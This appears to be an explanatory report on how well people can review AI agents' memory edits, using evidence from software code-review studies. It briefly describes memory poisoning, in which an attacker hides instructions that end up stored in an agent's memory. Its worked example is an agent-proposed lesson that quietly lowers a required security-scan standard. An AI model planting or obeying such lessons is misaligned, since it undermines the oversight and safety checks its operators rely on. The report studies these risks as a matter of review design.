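# What human review of AI agents' memory edits can catch: the evidence from software code review

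## How agents edit their memory and how people review the edits

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, such as reading files, running commands and calling other software, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. The model usually doesn't change between tasks, so what it worked out in one task is lost unless it is written down. Many agents therefore keep a memory, which is text they store after one task and read in later ones. A lesson is a single entry in this memory, written in ordinary language, that states a fact or tells the agent how to act. A memory edit is any addition, change or deletion of lessons.

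Some systems show each edit to a person, who approves or rejects it before it takes effect. Programmers have checked one another's code in much the same way since the 1970s, and researchers have used field records, experiments and surveys to study how well they do it. Hardly anyone has studied how well people review edits to agent memory. The evidence on code is the best available guide to what a reviewer of memory edits would catch, if it also applies to sentences, which is far from obvious.

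### From a finished task to a stored lesson

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian et al., 2026) describes a memory system of this kind that IBM ships in its own products. When a task ends, the system keeps the full record of what the agent did and the results it got. A language model reads that record and writes one to three short instructions about what to do differently next time. Similar tasks produce near-copies of the same instruction, so the model merges equivalent instructions into one guideline, and the system records how many went into it. Before a new task starts, the system can add either the whole set of guidelines to the text the model reads, or the most frequent ones plus a few from similar earlier tasks.

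In IBM's tests, the same model did the tasks, wrote the lessons and merged them. No person labelled anything, and the only outside judgement was an automatic check of whether each task had succeeded. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model, 147 task records produced 290 lessons and 191 guidelines. The share of test tasks that the agent completed rose from 79.8% to 89.3%, a gain that would be lost if a reviewer refused every edit.

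The wording of lessons depends a good deal on the prompt used to generate them. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) prints one prompt in full. The model is given the task, the actions and the outcome, and is told to write one to three "concise, actionable lessons learned" and avoid vague advice such as "communicate better". It must return only a list of sentences, with no place for the evidence behind a lesson or the conditions under which it holds. IBM's library does better here because it can store a rationale and the source task with each entry.

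Jayaram and colleagues illustrate the whole cycle with a single example involving expense claims. An assistant on IBM's watsonx Orchestrate platform tried to submit a claim before converting the receipt, a photo in the HEIC format, and ended up calling the submission tool twice. The system drew a lesson from that record, which was to convert unsupported receipts first. When another employee's claim arrived with a TIFF image, the assistant retrieved the lesson, converted the file to PDF and submitted once. In a finance system, a repeated submission can create a duplicate claim.

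### Why one bad lesson can affect many tasks

The same mechanism also carries mistakes into later work. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index into every new conversation in a project. With GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, mistakes can also reach other people. According to GitHub, a fact that Copilot stores about a code repository during one person's work becomes available to everyone who uses Copilot's memory in that repository.

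In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm one wrong memory record can do. They gave a coding agent the same 150 tasks twice, once with a correct record and once with that record corrupted. The agent reached a correct and safe outcome in 80.7% of cases with the correct record and 38.7% with the corrupted one. The rate of unsafe actions rose from zero to 42.7%. The researchers then ran sequences of four tasks, wiping everything except the memory after each task. Agents with correct memory completed 91.7% of the later tasks, compared with 1.0% for agents with corrupted memory. These tasks depended heavily on the record (deleting the corrupted version raised correct outcomes only to 45.3%), so a wrong lesson that the agent seldom needs would do much less damage.

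Peng and colleagues also tested having simulated developers approve or refuse each action instead of each memory edit. The agent took no unsafe actions, but it reached the right outcome in only 36.0% of cases. Refusing an action does not correct the memory that led to it, so the agent starts the next task with the same mistake.

A bad lesson may also come back after it is deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop in which a faulty rule affects how the agent carries out a task, the record of that task is stored, and the model later derives the same rule from the record. They found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this loop, but associations alone cannot show how often it occurs. The possibility of such a loop is a reason to stop a faulty lesson before the agent first uses it.

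*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes close to measuring how much a perfect reviewer would help, although its agents stored whole task records instead of lessons. An agent that answers questions about hospital records scored 16.9% with a fixed set of correct examples, 13.0% when it stored everything it did, including errors, and 38.9% when it stored only work that passed a strict check. The paper labels this check "human evaluation", but a program did it by comparing each result with the known right answer. The 38.9% score therefore reflects review without errors, whereas real reviewers make mistakes.

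### An example edit

Suppose a coding agent maintains a company's billing software. After a few days of work, it proposes the memory edit below as a diff, which shows exactly which lines a change adds and removes. A plus sign marks an added line. The first lesson was already there.

```
  lessons.md

  Round invoice totals only after adding tax.
+ The billing service accepts dates only as YYYY-MM-DD. Convert them first.
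+ When listing invoices, fetch pages until one holds fewer than 20. That is the last page.
+ The security scan takes 40 minutes. For changes under ten lines, the quick tests are enough.
```

The date lesson is correct, but the invoice lesson is wrong. This service sends only five invoices per page unless a program requests more, so the agent finds fewer than 20 on the first page, stops there and misses the rest.

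The invoice lesson is based on a real one. Jayaram and colleagues found a guideline in their system to keep fetching pages until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, and it failed a task that it had passed without memory. The system had derived the same guideline from many separate tasks, so by its count the guideline looked like one of the most reliable in the store. After the researchers rewrote it by hand, completion of the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%.

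The scan lesson reads like a tip for saving time, and everything in it could be true. The scan does take 40 minutes, and nearly every small change may well pass the quick tests. But the company wants a scan before every change, because a single line can open a security hole, and the lesson replaces that standard with a lower one.

### Six kinds of faulty lesson

The invoice lesson and the scan lesson have different faults, and a reviewer needs different knowledge to catch each. Six kinds of fault are worth distinguishing.

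| Kind | What is wrong | Example for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| False | The lesson states something that was not true when the agent wrote it | The invoice lesson |
| Out of date | The lesson was true once and no longer is | "The main branch accepts direct changes", after the team has locked it |
| Too general | The lesson holds in some situations and claims to hold in more | "Retry any failed request until it succeeds", learned on harmless lookups and then applied to payments |
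| In conflict with another lesson | Two stored lessons call for different actions in the same situation | "Run reports on the test database" beside "Run monthly reports on the live database" |
| Openly harmful | The wording itself asks for something that hardly any reviewer would accept | "Write full card numbers to the log to make debugging easier" |
| Changing what the agent aims at | The lesson alters the goal or the standard of the work, whether or not its facts are right | The scan lesson |

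Agents can store false lessons about people as well as software. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the long-term memory of two personal agents for proposals that the user had never acknowledged. Of the unacknowledged proposals in memory, between 86% and 100% were recorded as confirmed facts.

Out-of-date lessons are hard for any approval step to catch, because many of them were sound when they were approved. Peng and colleagues describe an agent whose memory records that a branch (a line of development in a code repository) is unprotected. The team later protects the branch, but the agent still relies on the record and proposes to overwrite the branch's history by force. In *Experience Rot* (2026), success with outdated experience fell from 46% to 26% as the number of earlier tasks of the same kind rose from one to ten, while success with valid experience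 stayed at 97% or above. Memory can also be wrong because an edit was never made. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) simulates stale memory by keeping an entry that a later step should have deleted, and that entry would not appear in any diff.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a memory that is too general, from a simulated science laboratory called ScienceWorld. The agent had stored the advice that a lighter, a fire source or an oven may be necessary to change the state of a substance. Many such tasks call for cooling or freezing. The advice is literally true because it says "may be", but it still pushes the agent towards heat.

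Agent memory stores accumulate contradictions over many sessions, according to *Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature that tidies agent memory. When two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily, according to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation.

An attacker can plant openly harmful lessons in an agent's memory by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, planted 30 hostile entries in a memory store and tested ways of cleaning it. When a harmful instruction was inside an otherwise correct memory from a trusted source, the only automatic method that removed it was wiping the store. The recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to read.

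Lessons that change what the agent aims at need their own category because fact-checking will not catch them. A reviewer could confirm both halves of the scan lesson and approve it in good conscience. The categories can overlap, though. If the memory already contained "run the security scan before every merge", the scan lesson would also conflict with that lesson, and a reviewer who saw the two together would be much more likely to notice the problem.

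### Two designs for approval, and systems without any

In September 2025, Augment Code, which makes a coding agent, added a step for users to approve the agent's memories. Before that, according to *How we built Memory Review* (Augment Code, 2025), the agent stored memories that users never saw unless they opened the raw file, and low-quality entries piled up. Now, when the agent drafts a memory, a note such as "1 Pending Memory" appears in the summary of its latest turn. Clicking the note opens a review screen inside the chat, where the user can approve, edit or discard the memory. The reviewer was just working with the agent, so they remember the task, but they are also in the middle of something else.

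Memorywire separates the two roles. It is a proposed common format for memory operations, meant to work across incompatible memory products. A program can mark a request to store a lesson as needing approval. The system then compares the proposal with what the memory holds and sends a message with the kind of operation (store, delete or merge), the agent's identity, the original request, the diff and, optionally, the reasoning. The reply records a yes or no, the reviewer, the time and any reason given. The agent cannot retrieve the new entry until the reply arrives. The reviewer can also merge the new entry with an existing lesson or delete an older one that it replaces.

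Two settings in memorywire affect which edits a person sees. Edits need approval only if the program requests it or a policy rule applies. The review interface also has an optional function that learns which patterns a reviewer always approves and, after a set number of consistent decisions, lets similar edits through without review. A long run of harmless lessons about testing could therefore let the scan lesson through unseen.

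The closest match to a code diff is Google's *Auto Memory*, an experimental feature of the coding agent Gemini CLI that is off by default. It drafts memory changes as patch files, the standard format for code changes, and holds them in an inbox until a person applies or dismisses them. Its future is uncertain because Google has replaced Gemini CLI with another product, according to *Gemini CLI*, a page from the memory software vendor Nowledge Mem.

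Many systems write to memory without human approval. Claude Code's automatic memory is on by default in local sessions. The model selects what to save, and the user can read, edit or delete the files afterwards. OpenAI's *Memories* advises users of the coding agent Codex to review memory files before sharing them, but the lessons are already stored by then. Munirathinam surveyed the main open-source memory frameworks and found none that requires a person to approve a diff before each write.

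Other products fall in between. Anthropic lets developers who use its hosted agents choose whether the tidying process updates memory automatically or waits for someone to review the changes (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Copilot has a permission prompt for storing a memory, which now shows whether the entry will be private or visible to all contributors (GitHub, *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, 2026). Copilot also checks stored facts against the code before using them.

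### Code review, old and new

In the 1970s, Michael Fagan developed inspection at IBM as a formal procedure built around a meeting. A small team with assigned roles, including a moderator and the program's author, first studied the material individually. They met to go through it together and record the faults, and the moderator then made sure the author had fixed them. An inspection took hours of several people's time, and teams used it on large finished pieces of work.

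Code review today is a lighter process. Davila and Nunes (2021) examined 139 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* and describe reviews of small, frequent changes, done through software tools without a meeting. The author submits a change with a short description. On GitHub this is called a pull request, a proposed change to shared files that waits for approval. One or more colleagues are notified, compare the new version with the old, write comments, and then accept the change, reject it or ask for rework. Augment's three buttons correspond closely to those three decisions, except that Augment's user rewrites the lesson on the spot, while a code reviewer who wants rework normally sends the change back to its author.

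### Faults found and faults present

Studies of review report two measures that are easy to confuse. The detection rate is the share of the faults present that reviewers find. Defect density is the number of faults found per thousand lines reviewed:

detection rate = faults found ÷ faults present

defect density = faults found ÷ thousands of lines reviewed

If a reviewer reads 2,000 lines and reports 6 faults, the density is 3 faults per thousand lines. The detection rate is 60% if the code held 10 faults and 20% if it held 30, but the density is the same in both cases. A high density may mean careful reading or just bad code.

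Anyone with a company's review records can calculate density. Calculating the detection rate requires knowing how many faults were present, which nobody knows for ordinary work. Users later report some of the faults that reviewers missed, but others are never discovered. Researchers therefore plant faults, or choose code whose faults they already know, and count how many reviewers find. Planting faults makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a planted fault may be easier or harder to see than a real one.

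The lesson is the natural unit for measuring how well people review memory edits. Two of the three lessons are faulty, so a reviewer who discards only the invoice lesson has a detection rate of 50%. A reviewer who discards all three has a detection rate of 100% but also loses the date lesson, which is sound. A test of memory review therefore also has to count the sound lessons that people reject.

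## Field records of change size, reading speed and faults found

Companies that review code often record how large each change was, how long reviewers spent on it and how many faults they reported. These records cover thousands of reviews under ordinary working conditions, but they seldom include the faults that everyone missed. The best-known advice on how much code to read at once comes from such records and relies mainly on defect density, the number of faults reported per line of code.

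### The Cisco study

The advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, and to stop within about an hour, comes from a study of 50 Cisco developers who worked on MeetingPlace, an audio and video conferencing system. Over ten months, ending in 2006, they reviewed every code change before it entered the shared code. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, an average of about 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the maximum the study later recommended.

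SmartBear, which made the review software, ran the study with Cisco and published the results in its own book. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that the study covered lightweight review "using our tool". The company had a commercial interest in finding that quick reviews with its software work well. That matters most for its claim that reviewers at Cisco found faults seven times faster than people in formal inspections, because nobody ran formal inspections on the same code.

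The software showed the old and new versions side by side and recorded the lines reviewed, the hours spent and the faults that reviewers logged. The researchers did not fully trust the logged faults, so they picked 300 reviews at random and read their discussions. Conley explains in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that they counted any code change that would not have happened without the review as a fault, so giving a variable a clearer name counted the same as fixing a security hole.

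Reviewers found an average of 32 faults per thousand lines. They found none in 61% of the sampled reviews, and in the rest the density was spread fairly evenly from 10 to 130. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's own summary on AgileConnection, reports that density fell sharply once a change exceeded 200 lines. SmartBear therefore advises treating 200 lines as a good limit and 400 as the absolute maximum. It also advises reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour.

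The one-hour limit doesn't follow from the other two, although the summary derives it from them. The summary argues that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or go faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. But someone who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour respects both limits and takes two hours. The limits mean that a 400-line change should take at least an hour, but they set no maximum. The one-hour limit may well be sensible for other reasons. The summary also cites other studies and the common observation that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes, and Conley reports that the book describes a sharp drop in faults found after about an hour.

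### Why defect density falls as changes grow

The drop above 200 lines looks like evidence that reviewers miss more when they face more code. But density has the number of lines in its denominator, so it falls whenever the faults found grow more slowly than the lines. Suppose that a reviewer finds two faults in every session, whatever the size of the change:

| Lines reviewed | Faults found | Faults found per thousand lines | Detection rate if all code has 40 faults per thousand lines | Detection rate if every change has 4 faults |
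|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 2 | 5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 5% | 50% |

Density falls by 90% from the top row to the bottom row. The detection rate may have fallen just as far or not at all, depending on how many faults the larger changes contained. Real code is probably somewhere between these two cases. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, cite earlier research in which large pieces of code had proportionally fewer faults than small ones. They also warn about an earlier study of inspections that had size on both sides of its equation, as a comparison of density with change size does.

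Very small changes exaggerate the pattern. One fault in a ten-line change is a density of 100 faults per thousand lines, and a reviewer would have to find 100 faults in a 1,000-line change to match it. The highest densities will therefore nearly always come from short changes, however carefully people read the long ones.

SmartBear's book describes reviewers as finding faults at a constant rate of around 15 per hour regardless of the size of the change, with somewhat higher rates in some reviews of fewer than about 175 lines. If large changes overwhelmed reviewers, the rate should fall with size. Across all sizes, the rate was below 20 per hour in 94% of reviews, but this figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes the 61% of reviews in which reviewers found no faults. Still, we would expect a roughly steady rate if reviewers had limited time and spread it over however much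 code they received.

A steady pace would also explain the speed limit. Density is the number of faults found per hour divided by the thousands of lines read per hour:

defect density = faults found per hour ÷ thousands of lines read per hour

A reviewer who finds 15 faults an hour finds 50 per thousand lines when reading 300 lines an hour, and 15 per thousand when reading 1,000 lines an hour. This density equals the study's average of 32 at about 470 lines an hour. SmartBear found that reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour had below-average density in 87% of cases. That apparent threshold is close to the speed at which a reviewer who always finds 15 faults an hour would fall below the average, so it isn't necessarily a speed at which people stop noticing faults.

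Records from open-source projects show the same pattern in much smaller changes. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, studied email reviews in six projects, including Linux and the Apache web server. They counted an issue each time a reviewer interrupted the quoted code with a comment. Doubling a change from 17 to 34 lines was associated with only 12% more issues when the number of reviewers and their experience stayed the same. If the shorter change drew one issue, it would have 59 issues per thousand lines, and the longer one would have 33. That is a drop of almost half, although 34 lines seem unlikely to overwhelm a reviewer.

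The count of issues includes questions and false alarms as well as real faults. The data leave out changes that got no reply, so every review has at least one issue, which makes the effect of size look smaller than it is. The number of reviewers mattered more than the number of lines, and one more reviewer was associated with 46% more issues.

The Cisco records therefore don't show that people read worse once a change passes 200 lines. Still, a reviewer with a fixed amount of time has less of it for each line of a longer change, and will find a smaller share of the faults if the longer change contains more of them. Keeping changes small then helps only if it gets reviewers to spend more time in total. Cutting a 1,000-line change into ten pieces achieves little if the reviewer spends a tenth as long on each piece. Likewise, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each lesson in an agent's memory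 edits will read thirty lessons no more carefully in batches of three than in one batch.

### Preparation time at Lucent

If time is what matters, the hours reviewers spend should predict how many faults they find better than code size does. Laitenberger and colleagues tested this at a Lucent centre in Nuremberg that developed optical networking equipment. The centre used a version of formal inspection in which reviewers prepared individually before the meeting.

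The data include 101 code reviews, most with about three reviewers. The median length of the code reviewed was 1,450 lines, not counting comments, and reviewers found a median of 14 faults per review. Participants usually spent a combined two to eight hours preparing for each review.

The researchers used path analysis, a form of regression that separates direct effects from indirect ones. In their model, larger code could lead to more reported faults directly, perhaps because it contained more faults, or indirectly, because people spent longer preparing. They took logarithms of all the quantities because they expected each extra hour to add less than the one before. Each coefficient gives the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one factor rises by one standard deviation and any other factor in the equation stays fixed.

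Preparation effort had a coefficient of 0.56. Size had a direct coefficient of 0.13, which was too small to distinguish from zero at the study's 1% threshold. Larger code did get more preparation, but the link was weak, at 0.287. Adding the indirect route gives the total effect of size:

0.13 + (0.287 × 0.56) = 0.29

This is about half the effect of preparation. The result also avoids the problem with density, because the outcome is the number of faults and size is used only as a possible cause. Preparation also predicted faults in Lucent's specification reviews.

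The coefficient for preparation has other possible explanations. Reviewers who keep finding faults have a reason to keep reading, so finding faults may partly explain the longer hours. Total hours also rise when more people take part. The researchers reran the analysis with hours per reviewer and got a coefficient of 0.52, so team size alone does not explain the result. The analysis left much of the variation between reviews unexplained, and nobody knew how many faults the code originally contained.

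The gains from preparation levelled off. Laitenberger and colleagues suggest that this happened because reviewers tire, deadlines cut preparation short and the faults left until last are the hardest to find. Each added reviewer also helps less than the one before. In their illustration, each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a given fault. If reviewers notice faults independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 64% with two reviewers, 78% with three and 87% with four. An agent's memory edit will usually have one reviewer, often the user, so most systems are missing the gain from adding a second.

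### Reading speed and the share of faults found

Neither Cisco nor Lucent could calculate a detection rate. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) came much closer in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, using records from the Personal Software Process, a course in which programmers write a series of small programs and log every fault they find. The programmers review their own code before they compile it (translate it into a form the computer can run). Compiling and testing then expose many of the faults that the review missed, which makes it possible to estimate a detection rate. The estimate is slightly too high because some faults are never found.

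Kemerer and Paulk analyzed two sets of data, covering 371 and 246 programs. Review rate was a significant factor even after they allowed for each programmer's ability. Participants who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or slower caught more than half of the faults in their code.

In *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), participants who kept to the recommended 200 lines an hour found between 52% and 55% of the faults, depending on the programming language and whether the analysis excluded outliers. Those who read faster found between 42% and 44%. The slower readers therefore found roughly ten percentage points more of the faults, but still missed almost half. Program size had no significant effect once the analysis included review rate, which again suggests that time per line matters more than length.

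Paulk found no speed at which performance suddenly dropped. Review rate, programmer ability, program size and coding time together explained only about a tenth of the variation in detection rates. Many reviews caught either all the faults or none. Participants chose their own speed, so those who read slowly may have been more careful in other ways.

The pattern disappeared among professional teams. Paulk examined 162 code inspections at an organisation that maintained a highly reliable system, where the recommended limit was 250 lines an hour. Teams that exceeded the limit found 72% of the faults and teams that kept to it found 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Paulk attributes this to the organisation having so many other checks that a weakness in one made little difference.

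The course data also come from people who reviewed their own work. They already knew what each line was for, while someone who reviews an agent's lesson has to work out where it came from. But people who review their own work are also likely to repeat the assumption that caused the mistake. The rate for someone reviewing an agent's lesson could therefore be higher or lower than 52% to 55%.

### Number of files and familiarity with the code

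Two 2015 papers from Microsoft also cover what the reviewer already knows. For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird asked seven developers to rate comments they had received on their code. The researchers rated 844 more comments and used the combined set to train a program to classify comments as useful or not useful. The program relied most heavily on whether the code's author had later changed the code within a line of the comment. They then ran it on 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews in five large projects, and it classified about 65% as useful.

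The share of useful comments fell as the number of files in a change rose. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford add in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that the fall became noticeable only at 20 files or more. Few memory edits involve anywhere near that many files.

Familiarity with the file made a much larger difference. When people had never reviewed a file before, 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, compared with 65% to 71% when they had. The share kept rising until about the fifth review of the same file, then settled between 70% and 80%. Bosu and colleagues suggest that newcomers don't know the design, so they ask questions or report problems that aren't there.

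Neither paper measured how many faults reviewers missed. Czerwonka and colleagues support their title by reporting that only about 15% of comments point to a possible defect, while at least half concern how easy the code will be to maintain. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly objects that we cannot infer the detection rate from this figure. Even a reviewer who catches every fault would have a low share of comments about defects if they also left many remarks on style.

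The measure also undervalues questions. The developers Bosu and colleagues interviewed did not count a question as useful if it only helped the reviewer understand the code. Under the invoice lesson, the agent stops at the first page with fewer than 20 invoices, and "Where does 20 come from?" would be an excellent question. A newcomer might well ask it, but someone who knows the service sends five invoices by default could reject the lesson without asking.

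Of the Microsoft findings, the one about familiarity probably applies best to agent memory, because someone reviewing lessons depends even more on knowledge from outside the text than a code reviewer does. A user who approves a memory mid-conversation has just seen the task but may know little about the billing service. Someone who maintains the service would know the page size but may not have seen what the agent did. Systems that route edits to a reviewer could send lessons about a service to whoever maintains it.

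### Notes from the author

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, programmers added notes to their changes to guide the reviewer before the review began. These notes did not become part of the code. Reviewers found very few faults in these changes, never more than 30 per thousand lines and most often none.

SmartBear considered two explanations for the low density of faults found in reviews with author notes. Authors have to reread their work to explain it, so they may find and fix their own mistakes before the review. Alternatively, the notes may narrow the reviewer's attention. If the author writes that a line calls a certain function, the reviewer may check that it does without asking whether the program should call that function. In that case, the density is low even though the faults are still in the code.

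SmartBear favoured the first explanation after reading reviews that had notes, in which reviewers often argued with the notes, asked questions or commented on other parts of the code. Conley was not convinced, citing personal experience of being less inclined to disagree once someone else is leading the way. Conley wanted to know how often reviewers found faults in the lines that authors had annotated, but the study did not report this.

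The number of annotated reviews SmartBear read is also unclear. Its summary mentions a random sample of 300 reviews that all had notes. Only 15% of the study's 2,500 reviews, or 375, had notes, so this sample would have included most of them. Conley describes the 300 as a random sample of all the reviews, used for counting faults, in which case only about 45 would have had notes. Ganssle, who reviewed the book, could not tell from it what counts as annotating or how annotating differs from writing decent comments in the code.

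Even reading all of those reviews in full could not settle the question. Reviewers who stayed alert may still have been less alert than they would have been without notes. The programmers who wrote notes may also have been more careful, so their code would have had few faults anyway. To separate these explanations, someone would have to add notes to some copies of a faulty change and not to others, and compare how many faults reviewers found.

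The question matters for agent memory because an agent can attach a reason to every edit. The benefit that SmartBear saw depends on the author taking a second look. An agent that writes the lesson and the reason in one go takes no second look, and if the same model checks the lesson afterwards, it may repeat the same wrong assumption. The reason can also still narrow what the reviewer checks. Suppose that the scan lesson, which lets changes under ten lines skip the security scan, came with this reason: "The last 30 small changes all passed the scan." A reviewer could confirm this and approve the edit without asking whether the company wants the scan anyway.

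An agent's reason for an edit can help when it reports what the agent observed, because the reviewer can then draw a different conclusion. If the agent wrote that it had received five invoices on the first page and concluded that there were no more, a reviewer who knew the service would see the mistake at once. The reason for the scan lesson only argues for the edit. Until someone tests how such reasons affect reviews of memory edits, a sensible precaution is to show the lesson and the task record first, and the agent's argument only after the reviewer has formed a view.

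### From lines of code to lessons

A limit of 200 lines makes little sense for a list of lessons. Many lines of code are routine, and a reviewer can understand most of them from the surrounding lines, but a lesson often makes a complete claim about something outside the file in a single line. The 200 lines of memory that Claude Code loads would be within SmartBear's limit for one sitting, but they could contain 200 separate claims about software, people and company rules.

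Reading speeds from code review don't apply well to memory edits either. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer spends 18 seconds on each line, so the three new lessons in the billing example would take less than a minute. That is enough time to read them and notice that they sound reasonable, but not to look up the default page size or ask the security team about the scan.

The useful unit is time per lesson, including the time needed to check the lesson against something else. SmartBear's advice to spend "at least 5 minutes, even on a single line" is consistent with this, because checking a change takes time however short the change is. The five minutes is a rule of thumb, not a measured threshold, and lessons will differ. The date lesson might take a minute to test with a single request to the billing service, while the scan lesson might have to wait for a colleague's reply.

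A cap on session length can also apply to memory edits, because it depends on how long people can concentrate, not on what they are reading. At five minutes per lesson, a reviewer could cover 12 lessons in an hour, and would need about 24 hours for the 290 lessons from IBM's tests or about 16 for the 191 merged guidelines. If each lesson were one line, someone reading at the recommended speed for code could finish all 290 in under an hour and a half. Any team that wants a person to approve every edit has to choose a speed within this range, and the field records on code give no reason to expect good results at the fast end.

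## Experiments on attention, order and the size of a change

Company records rarely show why some reviews found more faults than others. Experiments with planted faults measure the detection rate and can also show what affects it. To test whether a fault's position in the change matters, for example, researchers vary only the position and assign people to the different versions at random, so that each group has a roughly similar mix of careful and careless readers.

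These experiments also have weaknesses. Participants usually review unfamiliar code and know someone will look at their comments. Researchers use a few planted faults to represent all the faults that programmers make. The groups are also small. With 50 people in each group and a detection rate near 50%, chance often produces a gap of ten percentage points, so an experiment of that size can miss a real effect that would matter in practice.

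### Files that come last

GitHub and most other review tools list changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers work down the list. Bacchelli (2022) summarises observations in which, in more than half of reviews, reviewers started with the first file shown. In almost 40% of their moves between files, they went to the next one in order. A file's name could therefore affect how carefully people read it.

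In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) first examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files near the top of the list received more comments than files near the bottom. The correlation was weak (−0.20), but the pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting, and test files, which attract fewer comments and tend to come late in the alphabet. Comment counts don't measure how many faults reviewers find, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

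In the experiment, 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five short Java files. Two of the files each contained a planted fault that the participants did not know about. One fault was in a discount calculation. According to the description above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. The other fault was a missing "break" instruction in a shipping calculation, so the program applied a second charge to UK orders. One group saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the other group saw these two files swapped.

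| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount level | 34 of 56 people (61%) | 18 of 50 people (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 people (52%) | 24 of 56 people (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the discount fault were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds are the number of people who found the fault divided by the number who did not:

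odds when first = 34 ÷ 22 = 1.55

odds when last = 18 ÷ 32 = 0.56

0.56 ÷ 1.55 = 0.36, which is 64% lower

The share of people who found the fault fell by less than that, from 61% to 36%. This is a drop of 25 percentage points, or 41% of the original rate.

The nine-point gap for the missing break could easily be due to chance. But a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from 10 points in favour of the last position to 28 points in favour of the first, so an effect as large as the one for the discount fault is still possible. The experiment doesn't show that position matters more for one fault than for the other.

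The discount fault may be harder to spot than the missing break because a reviewer has to read the description, work out what the code does and compare the two, whereas an experienced Java programmer can recognise a missing break without understanding the rest of the calculation. One participant who missed the discount fault said that "there was not anything obviously wrong with the code".

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last file for 6.1 minutes, so they may have spent less time reading the last one. After revealing the faults, the researchers asked whether the file's position had influenced the result. For the discount fault, 73% of participants said no.

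Lessons near the end of a long memory diff are probably at a similar disadvantage, especially if a reviewer has to compare them with something else. The invoice lesson reads well, and a reviewer would notice its fault only by comparing it with the billing service's default page size. A lesson to log full card numbers would stand out almost anywhere in the list. Order is unlikely to matter much with three lessons, but an automatic tidying process may rewrite dozens at once. A system could start the list with the lessons that could do the most damage. If two people review the same edits, it could also reverse the order for one of them, so that the same lesson doesn't come last for both.

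### File order outside the laboratory

Two papers from 2026 look at file order in ordinary projects, though neither is an experiment. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) asked whether reviewers miss more bugs in files that come later. They collected 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and counted a review as having missed a bug in a file if the next change to that file was a bug fix.

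The share of such files rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. Across all files, the correlation between position and later fixes was only about 0.02. Even this slight relationship may have little to do with position, because only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes the effect of position with that of size.

The measure of missed bugs is also imprecise. It relies on words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' descriptions of their changes, and a later fix may concern a bug introduced after the review. More than half of the files counted as having a missed bug, which suggests that the measure includes a lot of ordinary maintenance. If position has an effect as large as the one in the experiment, this method could easily miss it.

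The other paper, *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), reports a survey of 1,355 developers. About 42% of them follow alphabetical order, but only 10% of those who rated it considered it optimal. 63.9% were concerned or unsure about whether file order affected their ability to find bugs. Only about 8% said it definitely had, and most of the others in that group answered "maybe".

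A survey cannot measure detection rates, and the participants in the 2022 experiment were poor judges of how position affected them. Rahman and colleagues also say that experiment found developers were 64% less likely to detect faults in the last file. That would put the detection rate for the discount fault at about 22%, but the actual rate was 36%.

### Faults that span two places

A delocalised defect is a fault that shows only when someone reads two or more separate places together. For example, a function may expect the value "to" before "from", while a call in another file passes "from" first, and each part looks correct by itself.

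In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli used this fault, among others, to study how reviewers combine information. Fifty people, 46 of them professionals, each reviewed one small change and two larger ones from jEdit, a text editor for programmers. Most also took a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They had to remember a series of letters while solving a sum after each one.

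People with higher memory scores tended to find more delocalised defects, with a correlation of 0.24, but for other defects the correlation was almost exactly zero. Total review time was more strongly correlated with the number of delocalised defects found, at 0.44. This fits the Lucent records, in which preparation time predicted the number of defects found, but in both cases people chose how long to spend.

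In one of the two larger changes, participants found on average 21% of the delocalised defects and 41% of the other faults. In the other, they found 35% of both kinds. The two changes contained only five delocalised defects in total, so the results depend heavily on which faults were chosen.

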